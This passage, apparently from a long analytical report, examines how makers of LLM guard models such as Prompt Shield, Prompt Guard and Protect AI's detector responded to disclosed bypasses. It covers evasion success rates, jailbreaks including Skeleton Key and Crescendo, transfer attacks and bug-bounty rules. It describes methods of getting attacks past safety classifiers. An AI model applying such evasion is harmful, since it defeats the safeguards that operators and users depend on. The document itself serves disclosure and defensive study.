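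### What the makers replied

Microsoft's reply is the best documented, although nearly all of the information comes from Mindgard. Microsoft acknowledged the first report within three days. By 18 June 2024 it had rated the issue as moderate in severity and was preparing fixes for later updates. Mindgard wrote that by October Microsoft had "deployed stronger mitigations". SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters* (2024), published that month, was vaguer, saying that the attacks had become less effective through either outright fixes or better detection. Mindgard seems not to have known which. Neither account includes a detection rate from after the change.

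The 2025 study doesn't show how well Microsoft's mitigations worked. In its 2024 tests, Mindgard tried five character-level methods on Prompt Shield, which had caught 89.03% of a set of unaltered jailbreaks. Four methods cut detection by 78% to 100%, and the fifth increased it. The 2025 average of 60.15% covers twelve methods, so the two results aren't comparable. If the researchers ran the later tests after October 2024, Microsoft's mitigations had left large gaps, but the publication date doesn't show when they ran them.

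Mindgard wrote in its summary that NVIDIA had acknowledged the report and that "vendors" were working on fixes, but did not say what NVIDIA planned to change. NVIDIA had released the detector in January 2025, two months before the report, and added it to its software catalogue in August. The catalogue page, NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, describes it as the best known public model for detecting jailbreaks at the time of its release. That description does not mention that altered jailbreaks had got past the detector 72.54% of the time.

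Meta, Protect AI and Vijil have no recorded reply beyond agreeing to the paper's release. Hackett and colleagues report that all parties agreed, and Mindgard thanked them for engaging with the process, so somebody at each company presumably read the findings. Their agreement doesn't show that they fixed the weaknesses or promised to. A maker may agree because the weakness is already public, as it was for Prompt Guard, because it never expected the detector to resist such attacks, or because it sees no way to stop the paper.

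*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes a different attack, which its researchers reported to the makers of five guard models in October 2026. The paper records no response from any of them at the time of writing, though they can't have had more than a few weeks to reply. The researchers released the work without an embargo because an informal version of the attack was already public.

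### Protect AI's two versions

Protect AI is the only maker in the study with two generations of the same detector, released on 25 November 2023 and 21 April 2024. It fine-tuned both from the same base model of 184 million parameters, so any improvement in the second was not due to size. The two versions missed the following shares of prompt injections.

| Prompt injections missed | First version | Second version |
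|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61.69% | 15.85% |
| With character-level changes, on average | 77.32% | 20.26% |
| With word-level changes, on average | 95.18% | 67.87% |

The fall from 77.32% to 20.26% is a real improvement, but much of it is because the first version was a poor detector that missed most injections, even undisguised ones. Character-level changes raised the first version's miss rate by about 16 percentage points and its successor's by about 4.

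Two of the twelve character-level methods still often got past the second version, one of them every time. If the other did too, the remaining ten succeeded only about 4% of the time on average, which is lower than the miss rate on unaltered attacks. The unaltered set probably included jailbreaks that the second version isn't trained to catch, which would explain its higher miss rate. Protect AI had blocked most of the character-level methods, but an attacker could still use at least one that always worked.

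Word-level changes raised the first version's miss rate by about 33 points and the second's by about 52, partly because the first version had less detection to lose. Upgrading would still have helped a developer whose attacker had this kind of software, because the first version caught almost nothing under such an attack and the second caught about a third.

Protect AI's improvement was not a response to Mindgard's disclosure. Mindgard dates its report to Protect AI to 12 March 2025, almost eleven months after the second version's release. The earlier date of February 2024, which would have put the disclosure two months before that release, belongs to Mindgard's work on Microsoft's filters. The March report also covered both versions, so Mindgard was presenting the newer one as vulnerable too. Protect AI may have trained the second version on more varied attacks or set out to resist altered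 text, but we can't tell which from the success rates, or whether the change led to more false alarms.

Many people were exposed to any weaknesses that remained. Mindgard counted more than 225,000 downloads of Protect AI's LLM Guard toolkit in March 2025 alone, though this figure, like the one for Prompt Guard, doesn't measure the number of users.

### From an open detector to a hosted filter

Mindgard's researchers also tested whether an open detector helps an attacker beat a hosted one. Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, so an attacker can't see which parts of a prompt most affect it. The second version of Protect AI's detector gives an exact score to anybody who downloads it. The researchers used those scores to decide what to alter, then tried the altered prompts on Prompt Shield. They compared the results with attacks that had relied on Prompt Shield's verdicts alone.

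The open detector helped the attacks a little. On prompt injections, seven of the eight word-level methods did better with its scores, and the average success rate rose by about six points. One method gained as much as ten points, but the best rate rose only from 69.96% (333 of 476 prompts) to 73.11% (348 of 476). An attacker who had already tried all eight methods and kept the strongest would therefore have gained only about three points from the detector.

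The jailbreak figures are too small to be strong evidence. Hackett and colleagues report improvements of up to 33.33%, but these are relative changes, and the 33.33% is a rise from 9 jailbreaks out of 78 to 12. The best rate rose from 12 out of 78 to 15. No method scored below nine, so that seems to have been the floor. In Mindgard's 2024 test, Prompt Shield had missed 11% of unaltered jailbreaks, which would be about nine out of 78. Several of the word-level methods may therefore have had no effect against it on jailbreaks.

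This is evidence of transfer, but it comes from a single pairing, and the experiment favored the attacker. The researchers assumed that the attacker could query the hosted filter without limit, and they sent it each round of altered prompts. An attacker who wanted to avoid Microsoft's attention would build the attacks entirely on the open model and try them once. The researchers did not test this kind of attack, whose success rate would better measure the danger that open detectors pose to hosted ones. In the experiment they ran, Prompt Shield's own weakness contributed far more to the attacker's success than the help from Protect AI's model.

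### How Microsoft updates a hosted filter

Microsoft's response to Skeleton Key, a jailbreak it discovered itself, shows how a maker updates a hosted filter. The jailbreak uses several turns of conversation to get a chat model to set its safety rules aside. In April and May 2024, Microsoft tried it on seven models from six companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all seven complied with requests they should have refused.

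Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes how the company told the other makers about the attack before publishing, changed the software behind its Copilot assistants, and used Prompt Shield to detect and block the attack for the models it manages on Azure, its cloud service. Customers using those models didn't have to download anything, but people running Meta's Llama 3 on their own computers got only the advice in the blog post.

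Microsoft had handled an earlier jailbreak, Crescendo, in much the same way. Crescendo spreads a harmful request over a conversation so that no single message looks dangerous, and filters that screened one message at a time missed it. Microsoft adapted its input filters to screen the whole conversation and found that this made the attack much less effective, even with the same detectors. The change resembles a code fix for an open guard, except that developers did not each have to install it.

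Even a central update to Prompt Shield doesn't help customers who haven't turned it on. Microsoft turns it on by default for models that it hosts through its Azure catalogue, but Mindgard found that customers who deployed OpenAI's models through Azure had to activate it themselves. Microsoft also recommends the strictest threshold but leaves the setting to customers, so their protection depends partly on what they choose.

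Being able to deliver a repair quickly doesn't make it quick to develop. Mindgard reported the Prompt Shield weakness in June 2024 and credited Microsoft with stronger mitigations by October, so the wait may have been as long as four months. Skeleton Key may have been easier to deal with, because Microsoft had found it and could choose when to announce it. Microsoft was then adding a new attack to the list that Prompt Shield should catch, whereas Mindgard had shown that Prompt Shield missed disguised versions of attacks already on the list.

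Outsiders also find it hard to check a filter that its maker can change at any time. Microsoft's account of Skeleton Key includes no detection rate from before or after the update. Microsoft wrote in *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025) that it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shield as new types of attack appear. Anybody can still download the Protect AI model that Hackett and colleagues tested and run the same attacks on it. But the version of Prompt Shield that let through 71.98% of altered injections may no longer exist, and customers have no public figure for any version that replaced it.

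## April 2025 onward: Prompt Guard 2 and the reports that followed

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 on 29 April 2025, nine months after Robust Intelligence broke the original and seven weeks after Mindgard sent Meta its own report. Meta had probably started work before it heard from Mindgard, because seven weeks is a short time to gather data and train and test two models. Prompt Guard 2 is a retrained release, and Meta documented it much more fully than its 2024 code fix.

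Meta released the new detector as part of a toolkit for protecting AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, web browsers and code editors. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit's three main parts. Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to check whether an agent's reasoning still serves the user's request. CodeShield looks for insecure patterns in code that the agent writes. Developers can also add their own rules, which lets them block a newly published attack without waiting for Meta to retrain anything. Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in its own products when it released the toolkit.

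The second author is Cyrus Nikolaidis, and the GitHub user cynikolai wrote the 2024 code fix, so the same person probably worked on both repairs.

### What Meta changed

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two versions. The larger has the same 86-million-parameter core as the original, while the smaller has a 22-million-parameter core and handles mainly English. The model card for both, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, describes changes to the training data, the labels, the training objective and the way the software splits up text.

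Meta expanded the training data, which combines public collections of harmless text and known attacks with injections Meta generated itself. It also added attacks from its own attempts to break earlier versions of Prompt Guard. The model card doesn't mention whether any examples came from outside researchers.

The second change addresses the kind of weakness that Robust Intelligence had found. Before a classifier scores a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed list. If an attacker can make a familiar phrase split into unfamiliar pieces, the classifier may not recognise the phrase. Meta modified the tokenizer to resist such attacks. Meta's sample code loads the tokenizer and the weights from the same page, so developers who call the model directly, whom the 2024 code fix had left out, should get this protection automatically.

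However, the card gives no detection rate for altered attacks before or after the change. Meta could have run Robust Intelligence's 450 prompts through both generations and published the results. Without such a test, developers have only Meta's description of the one change aimed at the original bypass.

Meta also removed the "injection" label because it had found the aim of detecting any text that might cause unintended instruction-following "too broad to be useful". *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) illustrates the problem. On documents like those an AI assistant might fetch to answer a question, the original Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless texts. Many of these were how-to guides and software documentation, which are full of ordinary instructions.

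Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. A web page that asks any AI assistant to recommend one product over all others may therefore be outside its scope, although Meta had illustrated the old "injection" label with an almost identical request. The narrower definition reduces false alarms partly by giving the detector less to catch. Meta therefore probably no longer meant Prompt Guard 2 to catch some of the task-redirecting instructions it missed in Biswas's test.

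### The new training objective

Meta gives most of the credit for its better results to a change in the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Like most classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 first computes a raw score for each label. Write *m* for the "malicious" score and *h* for the "benign" score. The probability that the model assigns to "malicious" is then

exp(*m*) / (exp(*m*) + exp(*h*)).

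This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Raw scores of *h* = 2 and *m* = −2 give a 98.2% probability that the text is harmless, and so do scores of 10 and 6. A second quantity, called the energy, keeps the information about size that the probability loses:

*E* = −ln(exp(*m*) + exp(*h*)).

The energy is about −2 in the first case and about −10 in the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which inspired Meta's method, used energy to recognise inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. In one example, an image classifier was almost equally confident about a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies of −11.19 and −7.11 were much easier to tell apart.

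Meta used energy during training instead. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It keeps shrinking as *p* approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the two scores further apart even on harmless examples that the model already classifies correctly. The model can memorise the harmless texts it was trained on, and may then give a high "malicious" score to a new kind of harmless text. Meta added a penalty for large negative energies on harmless prompts, which discourages very large scores for them. The penalty is intended to make the detector rely more on the features of attacks and less on whether a harmless text resembles its training data.

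The explanation is plausible, but Meta also changed the data and the tokenizer. The card has no comparison in which only the objective differs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new objective.

### What Meta measured

Meta compared the two generations on a private collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, drawn from datasets it had not used for training. It also tested them on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents.

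| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | AUC | AgentDojo attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 21.2% | 0.987 | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.998 | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 78.4% |

The first two columns are for English prompts. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The original could have an AUC of 0.987 and catch only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, because a detector with that catch rate can have an AUC as high as 0.992. The original came close to that limit, so its ranking must have been nearly perfect except for a small group of harmless prompts that scored higher than most of the attacks.

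Given these two figures, the original would have caught at least 86% of the same jailbreaks if Meta had allowed 5% false positives. Meta's 2024 result on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which came with 3.9% false positives, fits this. The jump from 21.2% to 97.5% is therefore mostly a reduction in false alarms. This is valuable to operators, who would have five times as many false alarms to clear at the higher rate. But it doesn't mean that the old model couldn't detect four fifths of jailbreaks, or that the new one is five times as hard to fool.

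*AgentDojo* (2024) is closer to real use, with 97 tasks, such as handling email or paying bills, and 629 security test cases. Each security test plants an instruction in the data that one of the agent's tools returns, then checks whether the agent carries it out. Meta set each detector's threshold so that the agent lost 3% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks, then measured how many attacks the detector prevented.

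*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's paper, gives the baseline for these percentages. Without a guard, 17.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.3% with the larger Prompt Guard 2. The same calculation gives about 5.7% for the original Prompt Guard. The new model is clearly better, but the gain is much smaller than the jailbreak results might suggest.

The figure also depends on how much usefulness an operator will give up. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with Prompt Guard 2, when the agent lost almost no usefulness. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports a rate of 1.7% with all of LlamaFirewall's defences running.

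None of these tests measures resistance to an adaptive attack. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts written before Prompt Guard 2 existed. The private jailbreak collection is a useful test of whether the detector can handle unfamiliar attacks, but nobody adjusted those attacks after seeing the detector's scores. Meta doesn't claim otherwise, and again warns in the model card that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past the model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade. That argument generalises from attacks on other defences, but it is a good reason not to treat 97.5% as a measure of how hard the model is to evade.

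### What outside tests found

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is the most useful independent comparison of the two generations. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. Liu did this without a language model, and so could be certain which tool outputs were harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the outputs and ran the detectors on both the original outputs and the ones with attacks. The study also used BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and programming advice.

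| Liu's results | Prompt Guard (2024) | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | 31.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | 53.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo injections caught | 9.5% | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| τ-bench injections caught | 2.9% | 57.9% | 60.8% |
| BIPIA injections caught | 36.0% | 10.4% | 31.7% |

The false alarm rates use the default threshold of 0.5, and the detection rates use a threshold that gives 1% false positives. If an application stopped a task whenever the detector flagged something, the original Prompt Guard would have stopped more than half of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 about one in fifty. These results confirm Meta's main claim on data that, except for AgentDojo, Meta did not choose.

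Liu's 9.5% for the original Prompt Guard on AgentDojo is far below Meta's 67.6%, but Liu counted flagged texts, while Meta counted attacks that failed to take control of an agent. Liu also added the model's "injection" and "jailbreak" scores. This was the right choice for text from tools, since Meta had recommended checking such text for both, but it included the injection label, which Meta later abandoned. If Meta used only the jailbreak score in its own test, that might explain much of the gap.

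On BIPIA, however, the larger Prompt Guard 2 did worse than the original, catching 10.4% of injections compared with 36.0%. Many of BIPIA's attacks are requests for something unrelated but harmless, with no instruction to ignore anything. The original caught 39% of that group, while Liu found that almost every other detector caught 20% or less. One would expect Prompt Guard 2 to catch fewer of these attacks after Meta removed the "injection" label. A developer who follows Meta's advice to upgrade gets far fewer false alarms and catches many more of the explicit attacks, but loses some protection against less explicit ones.

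Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless texts that appeared in the test, which makes all the detectors look slightly better than they would in practice. Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds because all the attacks were fixed in advance.

Operators who leave the threshold at its default may catch few attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on trigger-based injections, which are planted instructions designed to take effect only under some condition. At the default threshold, the detector caught 13.6% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.08%. Its AUC was 0.93, so most attacks scored higher than most harmless texts but still fell below the threshold.

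Fine-tuning, which Meta recommends, closed most of this gap. Over three rounds of training, the detection rate for attacks hidden in Wikipedia articles rose to more than 75%, but the false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text also rose, from 0% to 47%. The false positive rate on text from every other source stayed at or below 3%, so an operator who looked only at the overall average could easily miss the problem.

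### Trendyol's report

The first recorded complaint about the new release came from Trendyol, one of Turkey's largest e-commerce companies. Its security team tested LlamaFirewall while working out how to add language models safely to its developers' tools. According to Cyber Security News' *Meta’s Llama Firewall Bypassed Using Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, the team reported its first findings to Meta on 5 May 2025, six days after the release. About half of the 100 attacks the team tried got through.

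Cyber Security News identifies the tested model as the larger Prompt Guard 2, so the failures were in the repaired detector, not the 2024 one. Trendyol's report to Meta covered attacks in other languages and in disguised text. The team also found that CodeShield, a separate component with a different job, had approved a piece of insecure code. *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), a student's blog post from Claremont Graduate University, repeats the figure of one half, but it retells Trendyol's work and adds no new test.

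With only 100 attacks, the true rate for similar attacks could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The result also can't be compared with Meta's 97.5%, because the team was looking for ways past the detector, while Meta was testing it on collected jailbreaks. It is fair to conclude that a small team found several working methods in less than a week, and that some of them needed little skill.

Prompt Guard 2 is a trained classifier, and its larger version uses a multilingual base model, so Cyber Security News was wrong to conclude that the firewall largely depends on English keywords and exact matches. The practical complaint still has some force, because Meta evaluated the detector in eight languages, and Turkish, the language of one of Trendyol's successful attacks, was not among them. A Turkish company might reasonably have expected better from a model that Meta describes as trained on "both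 English and non-English" attacks, though a careful reader of the model card would have noticed that Turkish was missing.

Meta acknowledged the report and began an internal review. On 3 June it closed the report as "informative" and paid no bounty. Bug-bounty programmes use that label for findings that may be worth knowing but that they don't treat as vulnerabilities to fix. Trendyol had also reported a related hidden-text problem to Google, which closed that report as a duplicate.

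There is a case for Meta's decision. It had already warned that adaptive attacks would work, and every classifier misses some inputs, so a list of missed inputs doesn't by itself show a defect that Meta could fix. But Meta had advertised this release as more resistant to altered text. The new tokenizer may never have been meant to handle the kind of disguised attacks Trendyol used, in which case developers needed to know what it didn't protect against.

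Meta could have explained this in the model card with little effort. In May 2026, a year after the report, the card still had only its general warning about adaptive attacks. It still invited people to report vulnerabilities and promised that Meta would "look to incorporate improvements into future versions". Meta may have added Trendyol's examples to a training set for the next version, but neither Trendyol nor anyone using Prompt Guard 2 can check.

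On 3 June 2025, the security company SpecterOps published *Tokenization Confusion*, another finding against Prompt Guard 2. Meta has no recorded reply to it.

### How many systems still use the original

A lot of software still downloads the original Prompt Guard. In September 2026, Hugging Face's record for it showed 4,494,080 downloads. That figure covers only the previous 30 days, according to *Model download statistics*, a thread on the site's forum. This works out to about 150,000 downloads a day, more than two years after the first public bypass.

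Downloads can far outnumber deployments because of how Hugging Face counts downloads. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for a particular small file, usually the one that holds the model's settings, including requests that ask only for the file's details and don't fetch it. A program that already has the weights can therefore add to the count each time it checks whether its copy is current. If a company's automated tests load the detector 1,000 times a day, they produce 30,000 downloads a month, and 150 such companies would account for the whole figure, even if none of them used the detector to protect a live application.

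The download count can also understate use. A company may download the weights once and screen millions of prompts with them, and copies of the model on other sites are counted separately or not at all. Groq also hosts the smaller model, listed as *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, for three cents per million tokens, and developers who use it there never download the weights.

A May 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 lists 7,722 downloads in a month. That is far fewer than the original's count, but it doesn't measure how many developers have migrated, because Meta's sample code loads the larger version and developers who need languages other than English would also choose that one. The safest conclusion is that some widely used software still loads the original by name and will continue to until somebody edits it.

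Even developers who want to migrate can't do it just by changing the model name. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 under a different licence, the one for Llama 4, and a person has to accept its terms before the software can download the weights. Tool makers can help by choosing the newer model for their users, as Mozilla.ai does in its guardrail library. The library's *prompt guard* page lists only the two newer models as supported.

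### Whether Meta replaced the original weights

Meta could have helped people who never migrate by putting repaired weights on the old model's page for anyone who downloaded it again. The page's record shows a change on 12 November 2025, but not what changed.

The available evidence suggests that Meta did not change the weights. The record lists a checksum file, used to confirm that a download is intact, whose name contains the date 15 July 2024. A copy of Meta's files that another user uploaded around the time of the original release includes a checksum file with the same name. The match is only weak evidence, because Meta might have replaced the weights and forgotten to update this file.

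Liu's results are better evidence. Liu accepted Meta's licence to get the original and published the comparison in October 2026, almost a year after the change to the page. The original flagged 31.9% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6%. If Meta had put the new weights on the old page, the two would have given nearly the same results. The simplest explanation is that new downloads of the original still contain the 2024 model, although Liu may have downloaded the files before November 2025, and a smaller change to the weights might not show up in this comparison.

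Replacing the weights would have carried its own risk. An application that relied on the "injection" label would have stopped working properly even with no change to its code, and an operator would have been applying a threshold chosen for the old scores to new ones. Meta could have avoided both problems by retraining the original with its old labels, but it chose to offer a new model and leave the old one available.

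### Whether Meta still maintains these detectors

In August 2026, Meta's documentation still described Prompt Guard 2 as the "new updated model" and named no successor, although the same site was promoting Muse, a newer family of Meta models. Meta had therefore kept the detector available, but its newest version was sixteen months old.

The original Prompt Guard gets little attention. The May 2025 proposal to correct two lines of its page was still open in March 2026, even though it seems to have come from a member of the team behind the new detector. The account that made it, betodepaola, appears to belong to Beto de Paola, who co-wrote *LlamaFirewall*.

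Meta had LlamaFirewall in production in 2025 and may have improved its own copy of the detector since then without publishing the weights. Developers outside Meta would not benefit until Meta released a new version. In the meantime, they can fine-tune Prompt Guard 2, add their own rules to LlamaFirewall, or switch to another maker's detector.

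## 2023 to 2026: what counts as a reportable flaw

When Meta closed Trendyol's report without a reward, it followed a rule that most AI companies share in some form. They pay for security bugs, such as one that exposes private data, but usually not for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. This rule is a poor fit for guard models, because a guard model is itself a safeguard and the main way it can fail is by letting an attack through.

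### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed file can make a document reader run an attacker's code. The researcher tells the maker privately and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). The maker confirms the bug, writes a patch and releases it with an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and the one to install.

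The bug also gets an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue of security flaws. The maker, the researcher and customers can use the identifier to confirm they are discussing the same bug, and security software can use it to warn a company that still runs an affected version.

Many makers assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their own products. OpenAI (2025), for example, often reserves an identifier after it has confirmed a problem and started work on it. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the researcher not to share the details until the problem is fixed or sufficiently mitigated.

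### How each step changes for a classifier

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Among companies that build general-purpose models, only 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data-science and machine-learning platforms.

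A reporting channel doesn't guarantee a repair. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told several makers of commercial language software about a character-level weakness. The researchers got little response, and most makers did not fix the weakness at the time.

The evidence a report needs also changes. One malformed file is enough to prove that a document reader has a bug, but one missed prompt proves very little about a guard model, since a detector that catches 97.5% of attacks will miss 25 in every 1,000 even if nobody has altered them to evade it. The researcher has to show that some method makes the guard miss attacks it would otherwise catch, which means measuring the detection rate with and without that method.

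Flaws in a guard model are easier to report than flaws in a chat model in one respect: they are easier to reproduce. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak may work once and fail the next time, and some companies, including Meta, exclude results that can't be reproduced consistently. A classifier such as Prompt Guard gives the same text the same score every time, so anyone with the weights can check a report exactly.

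The publication deadline causes more trouble. Some companies tie publication to the repair instead of a date. IBM recommends that researchers wait until at least 30 days after a fix is publicly available, and Anthropic asks them to say nothing until it gives written permission. This is reasonable for a bug that a patch can remove, but a classifier may never reach a state everyone agrees is fixed, so a researcher who strictly followed such a rule could wait forever. A fixed deadline avoids this, but it may expire while the maker is still retraining the classifier.

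It is also unclear what counts as a "patch" for a classifier. After a good software patch, a malformed file no longer triggers the flaw, but a guard that missed 99.8% of altered attacks might still miss 20% after retraining, and its maker would have to decide whether that was a repair. Retraining might also raise the false positive rate.

An advisory, by contrast, works almost as well for a guard as for a document reader. Open-weight releases have names and checksums, so the maker can identify which versions have a weakness. The maker can also suggest precautions before a repair exists, such as adding a cleaning step or not relying on the guard alone.

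### Whether a missed attack can get a CVE identifier

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) took effect on 8 August 2024, ten days after Robust Intelligence published the first Prompt Guard bypass. Under these rules, organisations that assign CVE identifiers should not normally treat a detection bypass as a vulnerability. The rules give one example of an exception, a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so".

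This rule applies to detectors in general, so a guard model's misses are treated the same way as a virus scanner's. The CVE Program separately forbids its members from deciding a case based only on whether the product uses AI.

It is hard to say what counts as a specific pattern. Meta claimed that the first Prompt Guard detected jailbreaks and injections, but these are broad categories, and a maker could reasonably deny that either is a pattern. Meta later made a narrower claim, that Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer resists attacks on the way it splits text. The exception would best fit a cleaning step that was written to reverse one known alteration and failed to do so. An awkward side effect of the rule is that a maker that promises protection against prompt attacks in general is less likely to get a CVE entry than one that promises something precise.

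The CVE Program advises its members to accept a maker's judgement that a vulnerability exists, so a company that wanted an identifier for a bypass could probably get one. If the flaw is already public and the responsible member declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme has to decide. A maker's refusal therefore isn't final, but the detection rule would still apply.

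OpenAI has used its discretion to exclude such cases. Its policy on assigning identifiers leaves out jailbreaks and "policy bypasses", and it sends reports about them elsewhere. Without that exclusion, flaws in its open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, would be natural candidates, because OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software that it distributes, including flaws that users must act to resolve. It generally doesn't assign them to problems on its own servers.

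Other databases can fill part of the gap. An AVID entry, like the one for NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, gives people something to cite, but fewer companies have probably connected their security software to AVID.

### The bounty rules from 2023 to 2026

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to companies' bug bounty rules on AI between December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded an AI product from its programme, and August 2025.

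In October 2023, Google published a detailed list of the AI problems it would pay people to report. The list excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session, but included cases where an attacker "can reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and use this for malicious purposes. An alteration that reliably gets attacks past a guard model fits that description well, at least where the guard protects a Google product.

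Meta also opened its programme to generative AI in 2023. The following year, it said it welcomed reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as ways to extract training data (Meta, 2025).

Anthropic took a different approach in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" on a safety system it had not yet released. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), participation was by invitation, and a flaw qualified only if it was repeatable and produced a variety of harmful outputs.

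In May 2025, Anthropic raised its maximum reward to $25,000 for a test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). The rewards were for universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was therefore paying people to break guard models, but only hosted ones. The programme closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic began a new invitation-only programme for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

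No other large company had an equivalent standing offer at that point. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI did not offer bounties for any model flaws.

Google moved its AI rules to a separate programme on 6 October 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). It again excluded jailbreaks, along with prompt injections and what it called alignment issues. Google said in a statement that it didn't "believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format" for problems with content (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).

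An attack that changes a victim's account or leaks private data still qualifies, so Google may well pay for an injection that does either. SecurityWeek's list of what qualifies doesn't include the 2023 category for misclassification in a security control, and it is unclear whether Google dropped that category or merged it into another.

Meta restated its own exclusion around the end of 2025, according to rizi85's *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp*. A researcher had got the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions and reported this to Meta. After about a month, Meta closed the report as informative, explaining that methods for getting round a model's safeguards "are not eligible for a reward". It suggested using the feedback form for Llama outputs instead, but that form doesn't suit reports about Prompt Guard.

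OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026. It too excluded jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. The public bounty does reward prompt injections that take over a user's agent, if they work at least 50% of the time. This threshold shows that a bounty rule can cover a flaw that doesn't work every time.

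By May 2026, Anthropic's rules differed by programme. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report to a separate email address. Later in the year, after relaunching its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Researchers submit them through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. Anthropic did not mention payment in its announcement.

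Piao and colleagues found eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three of which accepted them. The most common reasons companies gave for refusing AI problems of any kind were a lack of demonstrable impact and the view that the model was behaving as expected. Other reasons were that the result couldn't be reproduced, that the risk was low, or that no patch was possible.

### Whether any programme covers open guard models

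IBM is the clearest case of a company offering money for attacks on a system that includes an open guard model. Its bounty programme for the Granite language models offered up to $100,000 in total, and its open guard model, Granite Guardian, was switched on from the start. IBM reasoned that there was little point in finding a jailbreak that Guardian could already stop. HackerOne, which ran the programme and chose whom to invite, asked for flaws "in the AI model or guardrails".

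This is close to how customers would use the two models, and it is a harder test than attacking either one alone. IBM had reported that jailbreaks of Granite with Guardian in place succeeded only 0.03% of the time on HarmBench, a public set of tests. People competing for money might find attacks that HarmBench does not contain.

However, a participant who got an attack past Guardian would still have needed Granite to comply to show a jailbreak of the whole system. IBM planned to use the reports to generate training data for Granite but did not promise to retrain Guardian. Neither company appears to have published results, so there is no public record of how many attacks succeeded or whether Guardian failed to block them.

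Mozilla pays for flaws in other companies' models through a programme called 0DIN. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails. It listed IBM's Granite and two Llama 4 models but named no guard model. It also listed "Other Models", so a researcher who bypassed Prompt Guard might qualify for payment.

| Programme and date of rules | Reward for getting past safeguards | Open guard models |
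|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | None | Not named |
| Google, October 2025 | None for jailbreaks or prompt injections as such | Not among the listed products |
| Anthropic, public bounty, May 2026 | None; reports go to a separate address | Not named |
| Anthropic, invitation only, May 2025 | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak | No; hosted classifiers |
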